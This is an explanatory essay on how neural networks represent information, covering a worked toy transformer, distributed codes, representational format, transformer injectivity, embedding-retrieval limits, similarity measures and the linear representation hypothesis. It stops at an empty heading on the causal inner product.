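# How neural networks represent information: vectors, tensors and what they mean

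## What are vectors and tensors in a neural network, and how can they represent anything?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, but they don't write the rules for producing the right output. Instead, a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the program until its outputs on a large set of examples come out right. In an image classifier, the input is a photograph and the output is a label such as "dog". In a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is a probability for every word that might come next. Everything the network computes between input and output is also made of numbers, so any information the network holds about fur, or about who is speaking to whom, must be in those numbers. Research on neural representation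 tries to find out which numbers carry which information, and what would count as evidence that they do.

The numbers in a neural network are either weights or activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The network computes new activations for each input it processes. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the basic step, in which each unit, or "neuron", multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result, which is an activation.

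### Arrays

In a neural network, a vector is a fixed-length list of numbers, such as (0, 1, 1, 0). A matrix is a grid of numbers with rows and columns. In machine learning, a tensor is an array with any number of axes, so a vector is a tensor with one axis and a matrix is a tensor with two. If a network uses four numbers per word, its activations for a three-word sentence fill a 3×4 matrix. Engineers usually run many sentences at once for speed, and eight three-word sentences make an 8×3×4 tensor, which has three axes.

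In mathematics, a tensor is more than an array of numbers. It is an object that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and the numbers in the array are only its coordinates. When the axes rotate, the numbers must change by a fixed rule so that they still describe the same object. A software array doesn't enforce this rule. The philosopher Colin Klein makes the same distinction for vectors in *What do Language Models Model?* (2025), using "vector" to mean a fixed-length list of floating-point numbers rather than the mathematical object that such a list can represent.

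It is still useful to think of vectors geometrically. Four numbers define a point in four-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. The dot product compares two arrows by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For example, the dot product of (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0) is 2. A dot product is large when two long arrows point the same way and zero when they are at right angles.

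### A three-word sentence in a toy transformer

Suppose a transformer, the dominant design for language models, has to continue the text "she drank hot". The first GPT model, which Klein examines, represented each word with 768 numbers. This example uses four per word, and their values are invented.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words; here each word is one token. It then looks up each token in a table of weights that holds one vector, an embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. (Most models also mix in a signal for each word's position. The toy leaves that out.) The result is a 3×4 array:

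| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| drank | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| hot | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. We will follow the last row because the prediction comes from that position.

The first step is attention. The model takes the dot product of the row for "hot" with each row up to and including itself, which gives 0, 2 and 2. It divides these by the square root of the vector length, √4 = 2, to get 0, 1 and 1. Then it raises the number *e* to each of these powers and divides each result by their total. This operation, called softmax, gives positive shares of about 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42, which sum to 1. The average of the three rows, weighted by these shares, is (0.16, 1.26, 0.42, 0). The model adds this to the row for "hot", which becomes (0.16,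 2.26, 1.42, 0) and now contains some of the row for "drank".

A real attention head does not compare the raw rows. It multiplies them by learned matrices first, $Q$ and $K$ for the comparison and $V$ for what it passes on. For row $x_i$ and vector length $d$ the update is

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,Vx_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{(Qx_i)\cdot(Kx_j)/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m\le i} e^{(Qx_i)\cdot(Kx_m)/\sqrt{d}}}$$

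and each layer runs several heads side by side. The matrices are weights. The shares $a_{ij}$ are activations, even though engineers call them "attention weights", because the model computes them afresh for every sentence.

The layer's feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), comes next and works on each row separately. In the toy example, the MLP has a single neuron. It adds the second and third entries of the row and subtracts 3, and outputs zero if the result is negative. For the current row, 2.26 + 1.42 − 3 = 0.68. The neuron then adds 0.68 times a fixed vector, (0, 0, 0, 2), to the residual stream, and the row becomes (0.16, 2.26, 1.42, 1.36). For the original "hot" row, the same calculation gives −1, so the neuron would have added nothing.

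Finally the model scores possible next words. Each has its own vector of weights, and the score is the dot product of that vector with the last row:

| Next word | Weights | Score before the layer | Score after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 2.78 |
| weather | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1.42 |
| slept | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.16 |

"Tea" and "weather" start with equal scores, as they should if the model's only information is the word "hot". One layer later, softmax turns the scores into probabilities of about 75%, 19% and 5%.

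Although every step adds something to the row, the whole process is not linear, and a vector added early does not simply arrive unchanged at the end. A short technical note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, explains that later layers compute their own additions from the altered row using non-linear functions. In the toy, adding 1 to the third entry after attention also raises the MLP neuron from 0.68 to 1.68, and so changes the fourth entry by 2. Real models also rescale their vectors between steps, which is another source of non-linearity. Only the final readout is a plain weighted sum.

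### Local and distributed codes

In the toy's embeddings, only "she" uses the first entry, while "drank" and "hot" share the second. This is a small example of the choice between local and distributed codes. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (*Distributed Representations*, 1986) call a code local if it uses one unit for each thing. In a distributed code, each thing has a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things.

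Distributed codes can represent far more items with the same number of units. Four on/off units can represent four items in a local code, but they have sixteen different patterns. (Hinton and colleagues use on/off units for simplicity. They add that units with several levels of activity would also work, as long as their precision is limited, because a single unit with unlimited precision could hold unlimited information.) They also consider how to encode the position of a dot in a plane. Each of $n$ units has a circular zone of radius $r$ and switches on whenever the dot is inside it. The zones are scattered so that they overlap. As the dot moves along a line, the code changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone, so more crossings mean finer accuracy. The line cuts every zone whose centre lies within $r$ of it, and the number of such zones grows as $n r$. In a space of $k$ dimensions,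 it grows as $n r^{k-1}$.

Larger zones therefore make the code more accurate. In six dimensions, doubling their radius makes it 32 times as accurate. If each unit instead covers its own small cell, accuracy grows only as the $k$th root of $n$, so doubling it in six dimensions takes 64 times as many units. But when many dots are present at once, each zone contains several of them, and the pattern of active units no longer determines where the dots are. Hinton and colleagues suggest, as a rough rule, that the best zone diameter is about the distance between dots that are present together.

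Overlap also changes how a network generalizes. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training adjusts the weights leading out of the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the network's output about gorillas and onions changes too. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training weakens the link between liking onions and the units that all apes share, but leaves the link from the units specific to chimpanzees. In a local code, learning about chimpanzees doesn't change the gorilla unit's weights, so a designer has to add a separate mechanism for generalizing. When the items are unrelated, this spillover is an error called interference.

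Hinton and colleagues tested this on a small network that linked 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen "meanings" through 20 middle units. It reached 99.9% accuracy. Removing one middle unit made several words slightly less reliable instead of erasing a single word. The network then made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of a different word. In another test, they added noise to the weights, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network with a few of the words left out. The omitted words also recovered substantially, although the random pairings gave them nothing in common with the others. If each word had been stored in a separate unit, there would have been no reason for retraining on the other words to restore the omitted ones.

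Networks don't always learn distributed codes, and the task affects which code training finds. *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* (Bowers, 2017) describes short-term memory models that learned distributed codes when they had to recall one item at a time, but learned units selective for single items when they had to recall sequences. Bowers's explanation is that overlapping patterns blur into one another when several are active at once.

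### Vehicle, content and format

Philosophers of cognitive science distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is the thing or property it represents. On a paper map, the printed lines are vehicles and the coastline is content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that machine-learning researchers use "feature" for both. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* identifies both uses in one well-known paper on vision networks, which applies the word to curve detectors inside the network and also to the dog heads that neurons recognize. It is safer to use "feature" only for the property of the input. Whether a model represents dogs or only fluffy things is then a question about content, and whether it does so with one neuron or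 a pattern over many is a question about vehicles.

The toy shows how easily one can get the content wrong. Its MLP neuron was active for "she drank hot" and pushed up "tea", and it looks for all the world like a detector of hot drinks. But run the arithmetic on "hot hot hot" and the neuron reaches 1, well above 0.68. (What a state must do to count as representing something, beyond correlating with it, is a large question with its own literature; most answers require that the network also use the information.)

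Besides a vehicle and a content, a representation has a format, which is the way its information is arranged. *The Formats of Cognitive Representation* (2023) by Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani illustrates this with female baboons, which keep track of how families rank and how individuals rank within them. These rankings are the content, and the vehicles are presumably patterns of activity in the baboon's brain. The format could be like a list of sentences ("A outranks B", "A outranks C") or like a family tree. When a baboon's rank changes, a list needs a separate correction for each affected pair, while in a tree one move changes all of that animal's relations at once. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp proposed something like a tree for this reason, and also because a language-like system would make it puzzling that baboons are not cleverer at other things.

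There are three main views of what determines a representation's format, and they can be compared using a single number that tracks temperature. On content-based views, the format depends on the kind of thing represented, so the number has an analogue format because temperature is a magnitude. On mapping-based views, the format depends on the function from vehicles to contents, so it is analogue because higher numbers stand for higher temperatures. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani hold that the format depends on the vehicles and the operations that the system can carry out on them. If the rest of the system only checks whether the number exceeds 30, the number has only two states for that system, however smoothly it varies. Similarly, the voltages inside a digital computer are continuous, but its circuits respond only to two ranges.

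According to Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, a format consists of "inner constraints", the values that each vehicle can take, and "outer constraints", the limits that one vehicle's value puts on another's. They compare this to sorting action figures by which joints move and where each joint can stop, and also by whether moving one leg moves the other. The toy transformer has both kinds of constraint. The output of its MLP neuron cannot fall below zero, which is an inner constraint. Its attention shares must sum to 1, so one can rise only if another falls, which is an outer constraint.

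An advantage of this view is that it explains what a system can and cannot do easily without comparing its representations to pictures or maps. For example, place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular spot. People often call them a map, but cells for neighbouring spots need not lie near each other in the brain. The cells form a web of probabilities, in which activity in one cell makes activity in certain others more likely. Such a web could represent any set of things with near and far relations between them, and there is evidence that the hippocampus also uses it for tasks unrelated to space, which one wouldn't expect from the word "map". The drawback of the view is that almost any difference in the operations could count as a new format. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani accept this and let the purpose of the explanation decide how finely to divide formats,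 so a given network has no definite number of them.

### The formats of a transformer

Klein applies a similar test to the residual stream by asking what stays the same under the transformer's operations. Without position signals, and with every word free to attend to every other, shuffling the input rows only reorders the output rows in the same way. Most language models let a word attend only to itself and earlier words, which gives the rows an order but prevents later words from altering earlier rows. For example, "fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" and a noun in "To fish, you are a giant", but its row is the same in both. Klein concludes that the format is at most linear, a list rather than a tree, and that transformers therefore do not process language as people do.

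The conclusion seems too strong. Klein concedes that a later row could hold the structure of everything before it, but sets this possibility aside because no obvious mechanism would put that structure there. But the shuffling argument concerns relations between rows and has little bearing on how the hundreds of numbers inside one row are related. Millière and Buckner also cite studies that traced how language models handle grammatical dependencies between distant words.

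In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that a transformer has several kinds of vehicle and several formats, so it may be a mistake to look for only one format. The weights store different information from what the temporary activations carry. Some of the content in the activations lies in directions in the vector space, and some lies in the relations between vectors, which attention picks up when it compares them.

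Vehicles also differ in format. Some are only labels. A token's number in the vocabulary list can be one, since entries 318 and 319 need not have anything in common. Others have an analogue structure, in which relations among the vehicles mirror relations among the things they stand for, as when words with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. Mallory reserves the term "structural representation" for cases where the system also uses the mirrored relation. Attention does so because it computes the dot product of two words' vectors. An older recurrent network, which processes a text word by word and compresses it into one running vector, has no operation that compares two words' vectors, so it doesn't use any information in their closeness. According to Mallory, using this relation is a large part of what makes attention powerful.

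Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, sees no such division. In Maley's view, a photograph or a map represents in the same way as a thermometer, but in more dimensions. Mallory concedes that the mapping from vehicles to contents only has to preserve relations and need not be one-to-one, so two different vectors may stand for the same thing. But Mallory keeps the distinction by separating the dimensions in which a medium can vary from the dimensions to which the system's operations are sensitive. A medium can vary in more dimensions without the operations becoming sensitive to any more of them.

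The last step of the toy transformer is an example of this. The final row was (0.16, 2.26, 1.42, 1.36). Its second entry had mattered a good deal earlier, first to attention and then to the MLP neuron. But all three candidate words have a weight of zero for that entry, so changing it from 2.26 to 100 just before the readout would still give "tea" a score of 2.78.

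## What does an array of numbers capture, and what does it leave out?

A vector in a mid-sized language model may have 4,096 entries. At 16 bits per entry, the whole vector has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits, so a single vector could in principle store an exact sequence of about 3,900 tokens, or around ten pages of a novel.

The number of patterns an array's bits can form sets an upper limit on the information it can hold. This limit is the same for a trained network, an untrained one and a block of random noise of the same size. Whether a network's vectors preserve its input depends on the steps that compute them, and some of those steps appear to destroy information. For instance, the MLP neuron in the toy transformer outputs zero for every negative sum, and attention blends several rows into one average.

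### Different texts, different vectors

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers almost never lose their input in this way. The theorem covers standard language models with smooth activation functions, whose weights start at random values and are trained for any finite number of steps. With probability one, such a model produces different vectors at the last token position for any two different texts. Mathematicians call such a mapping injective.

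The proof treats the squared distance between the final vectors of two different texts as a function of the weights. This function is "real-analytic" because it is built from sums, products, exponentials and similar parts, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a curve drawn on paper has no area. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the texts different vectors, such as one where an attention head copies the first token on which they differ. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both texts the same vector. Training doesn't change this, because a gradient step bends and stretches the space of weights but doesn't flatten regions that have volume.

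The toy transformer produces a collision. "She drank hot" and "drank she hot" end in exactly the same last row because the toy has no position signals and attention takes the same average in either order. Nikolaou and colleagues mention similar hand-made collisions, such as those made by giving two tokens identical embeddings, but random initialization doesn't produce them.

They also looked for collisions in real models by running 100,000 texts and comparing the last vectors of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. No two vectors were the same. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, both well above their collision threshold of 0.000001. For two smaller models, they took the ten texts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. None of the resulting 343 billion pairs per model collided. *Transformer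 Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits.

However, the theorem treats activations as real numbers with endless digits, and computers store only a few digits of each number. A vector of 65,536 bits has at most 2^65,536 possible values. Possible texts outnumber these values once texts exceed about 3,900 tokens, and many models accept much longer inputs. Some long texts must therefore produce the same last vector, though a random search would almost certainly not find a pair.

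Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that turns activations back into text. It tries candidates for the first token, runs the model on each and keeps the one whose vector matches the observed vector. It then repeats this for each later token. On OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour. SIPIT needs the vectors at every position. The last vector alone should also determine the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering the text from it for future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also treats the problem as having only one correct answer, which is hard to compute.

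Information can be present in a vector without being easy to use. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a method fails to read something from a model's activations, the information is still there. They are right, but presence is then a very weak finding, because the theorem holds at initialization, before the network has learned anything. The last vector of an untrained network already determines whether the text is a question, which language it is in and whether its third word rhymes with its ninth. Training changes which of these facts the next layer can extract with a weighted sum or an attention head. This fits Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's view that format depends as much on the available operations as on the vehicles.

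### Coordinates and distance

An array of numbers does not indicate what its axes stand for, which measure of distance matters or, if the input contains several objects, which properties belong to which object.

The axes are partly a matter of choice, as a little algebra shows. Suppose a layer produces the vector $h$ and the next step multiplies it by the weights $W$. Take any invertible matrix $M$, replace $h$ by $Mh$ and replace $W$ by $WM^{-1}$. The output is

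$$(WM^{-1})(Mh) = Wh,$$

exactly as before. The network computes the same function with different numbers inside.

Distances and angles do change. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is their dot product divided by both lengths. Let $M$ be diag(1, 10), which leaves the first axis alone and stretches the second tenfold:

| | First input | Second input | Readout weights | Outputs | Cosine between inputs |
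|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | 3 and 5 | 0.71 |
| After *M* | (1, 0) | (1, 10) | (3, 0.2) | 3 and 5 | 0.10 |

The two inputs would look similar to someone inspecting the first network and nearly unrelated to someone inspecting the second. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) describes this as a dependence on the metric, the rule for measuring lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product of the changed vectors $Mu$ and $Mv$ equals $u^\top G v$, where $u$ and $v$ are the old vectors and $G = M^\top M$, so changing the vectors is equivalent to keeping them and changing the metric. The function the network computes doesn't single out one $G$ as correct.

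Cain tested this on two small trained image classifiers by inserting an $M$ before the final readout and its inverse into the readout weights. Every prediction stayed the same. The cosine between two images' vectors changed by an average of 0.13 on a dataset of handwritten digits and 0.05 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after, and the lists had an overlap of about 0.72 in both tests. This measure divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists, so about eight of the ten stayed the same. Cain overstates the effect by taking 0.72 to mean that 28% of the neighbours changed, but some neighbours did change even though the predictions didn't.

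One response is to choose a metric and state it. Cain suggests whitening, which chooses $M$ so that the activations vary equally in all directions. The resulting metric depends on which texts or images are used to measure the variation. Another option for language models is the causal inner product, which makes concepts that can vary independently perpendicular to each other.

### Special axes

Cain's $M$ comes just before a purely linear step. Most other places in a network allow less freedom because some of the network's operations treat each axis separately.

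The clearest case is the function inside an MLP neuron, which acts on one entry at a time. The toy transformer's version turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the axes are first rotated by 45°, the same vector has the coordinates (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). No choice of later weights can correct this for all inputs. One can still reorder the neurons or multiply each by its own positive number, but not mix them. An MLP neuron is therefore a real unit of the network's computation, whether or not it has a readable meaning.

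No such function acts directly on the residual stream. Layers read from it and write to it through matrices, which can absorb a rotation. They could absorb a stretch too, except that many models divide each vector by its root-mean-square size before a layer reads it. A rotation leaves that size unchanged, but diag(1, 10) multiplies the length of (1, 0) by 1 and that of (1, 1) by about 7. No fixed weight matrix can undo a factor that varies with the input. Layer normalization, an older version, also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1).

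In trained models, some coordinates of the residual stream stand out, even though in theory one rotation of the stream is about as good as another and no single coordinate should be special. *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026) reports that in text encoders of the BERT family, one coordinate holds 5 to 6% of the squared length of every embedding. In a vector of 768 numbers, an even share would be 0.13%.

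The paper gives no cause, but the optimizer is a plausible one. Adam, a widely used training method, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. If the first gradient is (1, 0), Adam takes one unit step along the first axis. In axes rotated by 45°, the same gradient is (0.71, 0.71), and Adam takes a unit step along both axes, so it moves 1.41 times as far. For most gradients, the direction changes too. Plain gradient descent makes the same move in either set of axes, so it gives neither set a special role.

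Rounding also acts on each coordinate separately. Engineers can compress embeddings by rounding every entry to a multiple of one step size. If they choose the step to fit the largest entry, the outsized coordinate in those BERT-family encoders makes the step four times coarser than the other coordinates need.

### The limits of vector search

Even when the axes and the metric are settled, a vector with a fixed number of dimensions can have only a limited number of relations to other vectors. This limit affects embedding search, in which a network turns each document into a vector in advance and each query into a vector when it arrives. The search engine then returns the $k$ documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's.

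Suppose four documents have vectors at the north, east, south and west points of a circle. A query is a direction in the same plane, and the two documents nearest to it are always neighbours on the circle, so north and south can never be the top two. If a user wants exactly those two documents, two dimensions are not enough.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, turned this into a general bound. Suppose that all vectors have length 1 and that every set of $k$ documents out of $n$ must be the top result of some query, with a lead of at least $2\gamma$ over the best document outside the set. Two queries that retrieve different sets must then lie at least $2\gamma$ apart, and a $d$-dimensional sphere has room for only a limited number of such points. This gives

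$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d.$$

For a fixed dimension, the left side eventually outgrows the right, so some sets of documents can no longer be the top results of any query with that lead. With a lead of 0.2, retrieving every possible set of ten from a million documents takes at least 52 dimensions.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) showed in *R2k is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that without the required lead, $2k$ dimensions are enough for any number of documents. They place the documents along a curve that bends so that a flat cut can separate any $k$ points from all the rest. Four dimensions would then be enough to separate any pair of documents from the rest of a library of any size.

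Numerical precision limits what an array can capture. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, calculated the margin that a construction in $2k+1$ dimensions guarantees. For pairs from a million documents, it is about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, but a 16-bit number has only about three significant digits. Small leads also cause problems in practice. According to Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, rounding a model's numbers changed 14 to 46% of its top search results even when its classification accuracy was maintained. The top result is certain to stay first only if its lead is more than twice the largest rounding error.

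A good margin doesn't require very many dimensions, though. Bangachev and colleagues proved that the best possible margin for retrieving any $k$ of $n$ documents needs a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$. For ten results, going from a million documents to a billion raises this number by only about 60%. But the best possible margin shrinks as $k$ grows. Wang and colleagues put the ceiling at about $1/\sqrt{k}$ for large collections, which is 0.1 for sets of 100. Weller and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of 425 dimensions for retrieving any 100 of a million documents with a margin of 0.2, but that margin is above the ceiling, so no number of dimensions would achieve it.

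In the first of two experiments, Weller and colleagues dropped the language model and adjusted the vectors directly, to see how many documents a given dimension could handle when every pair had to be retrievable. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated a limit of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. These estimates probably reflect the training objective more than geometry. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different objective, the sigmoid loss, and needed close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents.

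The second experiment tested real models on a benchmark called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things a person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes apples?". Each query has two correct documents, always drawn from the same group of 46, so the queries cover nearly all of the group's 1,035 possible pairs. The best embedding models found fewer than 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results. *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a summary on the site DeepLearning.AI, gives 19% for Promptriever, 16% for GritLM and about 10% for Google's Gemini Embeddings. BM25, a decades-old method that matches keywords, reached nearly 90%.

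The theorem can't explain these low scores. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents, and the models had between 1,024 and 4,096. Yet even on a version with only those 46 documents, the best model found fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two results. Unfamiliar wording doesn't explain the scores either, since training a model on similar examples raised its top-ten score only from near zero to 2.8%.

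In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested whether retrieval fails because no suitable query vector exists or because the network doesn't produce one. They took document vectors from existing models and, for each query, searched directly for a query vector that would rank the correct documents first. On nearly all of 20 datasets, the vectors they found achieved at least 95% recall. The networks that produce query vectors from text rarely passed 50% and often stayed below 25%, even after further training. On LIMIT, one network learned its training queries perfectly but found only 7% of the correct documents for new queries.

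This ceiling is a generous one, because the search knows the right answers and has hundreds or thousands of free numbers with which to fit them. It shows that the document vectors leave room for good queries. Whether a network can learn to get from the words of a question to the right place is another matter, and Wikum and colleagues prove that this step can be very hard. In their artificial task, each part of a document's code depends on whether a hidden set of keywords occurs an odd or even number of times in the query. A small network could answer perfectly, yet any learner that sees only averages over the training data would need exponentially many of them. (A learner that can look at single examples solves the task quickly, and the authors call the task contrived.)

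Some tasks do need more than one vector per item. Multi-vector models keep a vector for every token and match query tokens to document tokens. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs searches for which single vectors need exponential size while multi-vector models need only polynomial size. On LIMIT, the multi-vector model that Wikum and colleagues trained found 99.8% of the correct documents for new queries.

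### Comparing two networks

Because the same information can be written in different coordinates, it is hard to tell whether two networks represent the same things. Entry 17 in one need not match entry 17 in the other, even if the networks differ only in their random starting weights. Researchers often compare how each network relates inputs to one another instead of comparing individual entries.

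Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does this in three steps. First, run the same inputs through both networks and subtract each network's average vector. Second, for each network, make a table $K$ of the dot products between every pair of inputs. Third, treat the two tables as long vectors and take the cosine between them:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_aK_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(K_b^2)}}$$

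Here Tr(*K*ₐ*K*_b) is the sum of the products of matching entries. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if this sum is zero.

Rotating one network's vectors doesn't change their dot products, so it doesn't affect CKA, but stretching the vectors along one axis can change both. Suppose one network represents four inputs as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a second network has the same vectors with the second coordinate multiplied by 10. The CKA between the two sets is 0.71, although a linear layer could turn either set into the other.

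Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, lowers the score further. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) models a network's activations as $y = Az$, where $z$ lists the values of $n$ features and the matrix $A$ compresses them into $m$ dimensions. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, CKA depends only on the two networks' matrices $A^\top A$, which record how much each pair of features overlaps. Two networks that hold identical features but compress them with independent random matrices get a score of roughly $m/(m+n)$, or 0.09 for 1,000 features in 100 dimensions.

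The distortion can even reverse a ranking. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, two networks that shared only some of their features could score as more similar than two networks with identical features, if the identical pair was more tightly compressed. The compressed networks still contained the features. Training sparse autoencoders, which are designed to express activations as combinations of a few features, largely restored the measured similarity between the simulated networks.

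A similar pattern appeared in DINO and CLIP, two families of vision models. For most pairs of models, the features recovered from one model predicted the other's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. This evidence is weaker than that from the simulations because the autoencoders were trained partly to predict one model's activations from the other's features, which may account for some of the improvement.

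These problems bear on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on one model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. Part of the evidence is that larger models get higher similarity scores. Liu and colleagues offer another explanation: larger models have to compress their features less, so their scores would be higher even if smaller models already shared the same features.

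In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues tested the hypothesis again. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, the trend was less robust for measures that compare all distances at once than for measures of local structure, meaning which inputs are each other's near neighbours. That supports a more modest claim, that networks' representations converge on which inputs are close together but not on the overall layout. But neighbours also depend on the metric. In Cain's tests, a transformation that left every prediction the same changed one or two of every ten neighbours.

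## Is a concept a direction in the vector space?

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a neural network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. One direction might represent "this text is in French" and another "this word is plural", and a vector's position along each direction would give the value of that feature. Anyone who knew the direction could then read the feature with a single dot product and change it by adding a vector along that direction. The angle between two directions depends on the choice of axes, but whether a feature has a direction doesn't, because an invertible matrix maps every line through the origin to another line through the origin.

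The idea became popular in 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues examined the word vectors that a language model had learned. The arrow from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the arrow from "king" to "queen", so adding it to "king" gave a point near "queen". This method fails on many other analogies. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that a popular set of word vectors called GloVe solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

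Nelson Elhage and colleagues stated the hypothesis in its present form in 2022. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2025, many of which assumed the hypothesis to justify a method. The hypothesis has a strong version, in which all features are directions, and a weak version, in which some are. As Lee and colleagues complain, the weak version is hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is a feature it doesn't cover. The strong version is easier to test, and there are now several good counterexamples to it.

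### Measuring and adding

Researchers had been using "direction" in three senses. Some meant the difference between two words' vectors, such as those for "king" and "queen". Others meant a vector whose dot product with an activation gives the probability of a concept. Still others meant a vector that, when added to an activation, changes one concept in the output and leaves the rest alone. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) set out to define and connect these senses in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

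Their definitions apply to the last step of a language model, where a vector λ represents the text so far and each possible next word has a vector of weights γ(word). The word's score is the dot product λ·γ(word), as in the readout of the toy transformer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A concept is anything about the output that can change while everything else stays the same. Two words that differ only in that respect, such as "king" and "queen", form a counterfactual pair. The concept male⇒female has a direction in the first sense if the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and so on all point the same way, even if their lengths differ.

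Such a direction can also measure the concept. If the next word must be "king" or "queen", softmax makes the logarithm of the odds equal to the difference between the two scores:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda\cdot\gamma(\text{queen}) - \lambda\cdot\gamma(\text{king}) = \lambda\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

The dot product of λ with the gender direction therefore gives the log odds, up to a scale that depends on the word pair. A probe (a small classifier trained on activations) may learn something slightly different. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe for gender could also pick up signs of French, but the direction computed from word pairs would not.

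Adding takes a different arrow, as a two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (0, 0) | queen (1, 0) |
| French | roi (1, 1) | reine (2, 1) |

Changing a word from male to female always adds (1, 0) to its vector, and changing it from English to French always adds (1, 1). Suppose we add (1, 0) to λ to make the output more female. The log odds of "queen" over "king" rise by (1, 0)·(1, 0) = 1. But the log odds of "roi" over "king" also rise by (1, 0)·(1, 1) = 1, so the output becomes more French too. To change only the gender, we should add (1, −1), which raises the first log odds by 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

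Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the same point in general terms in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If every activation $h$ becomes $Mh$, an arrow $v$ between two activations becomes $Mv$, while the weights $w$ of a probe must become $(M^{-1})^\top w$ to give the same readings. The two kinds of vector therefore transform differently, although software stores both as lists of the same length. Yao and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one does not necessarily support another.

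### The causal inner product

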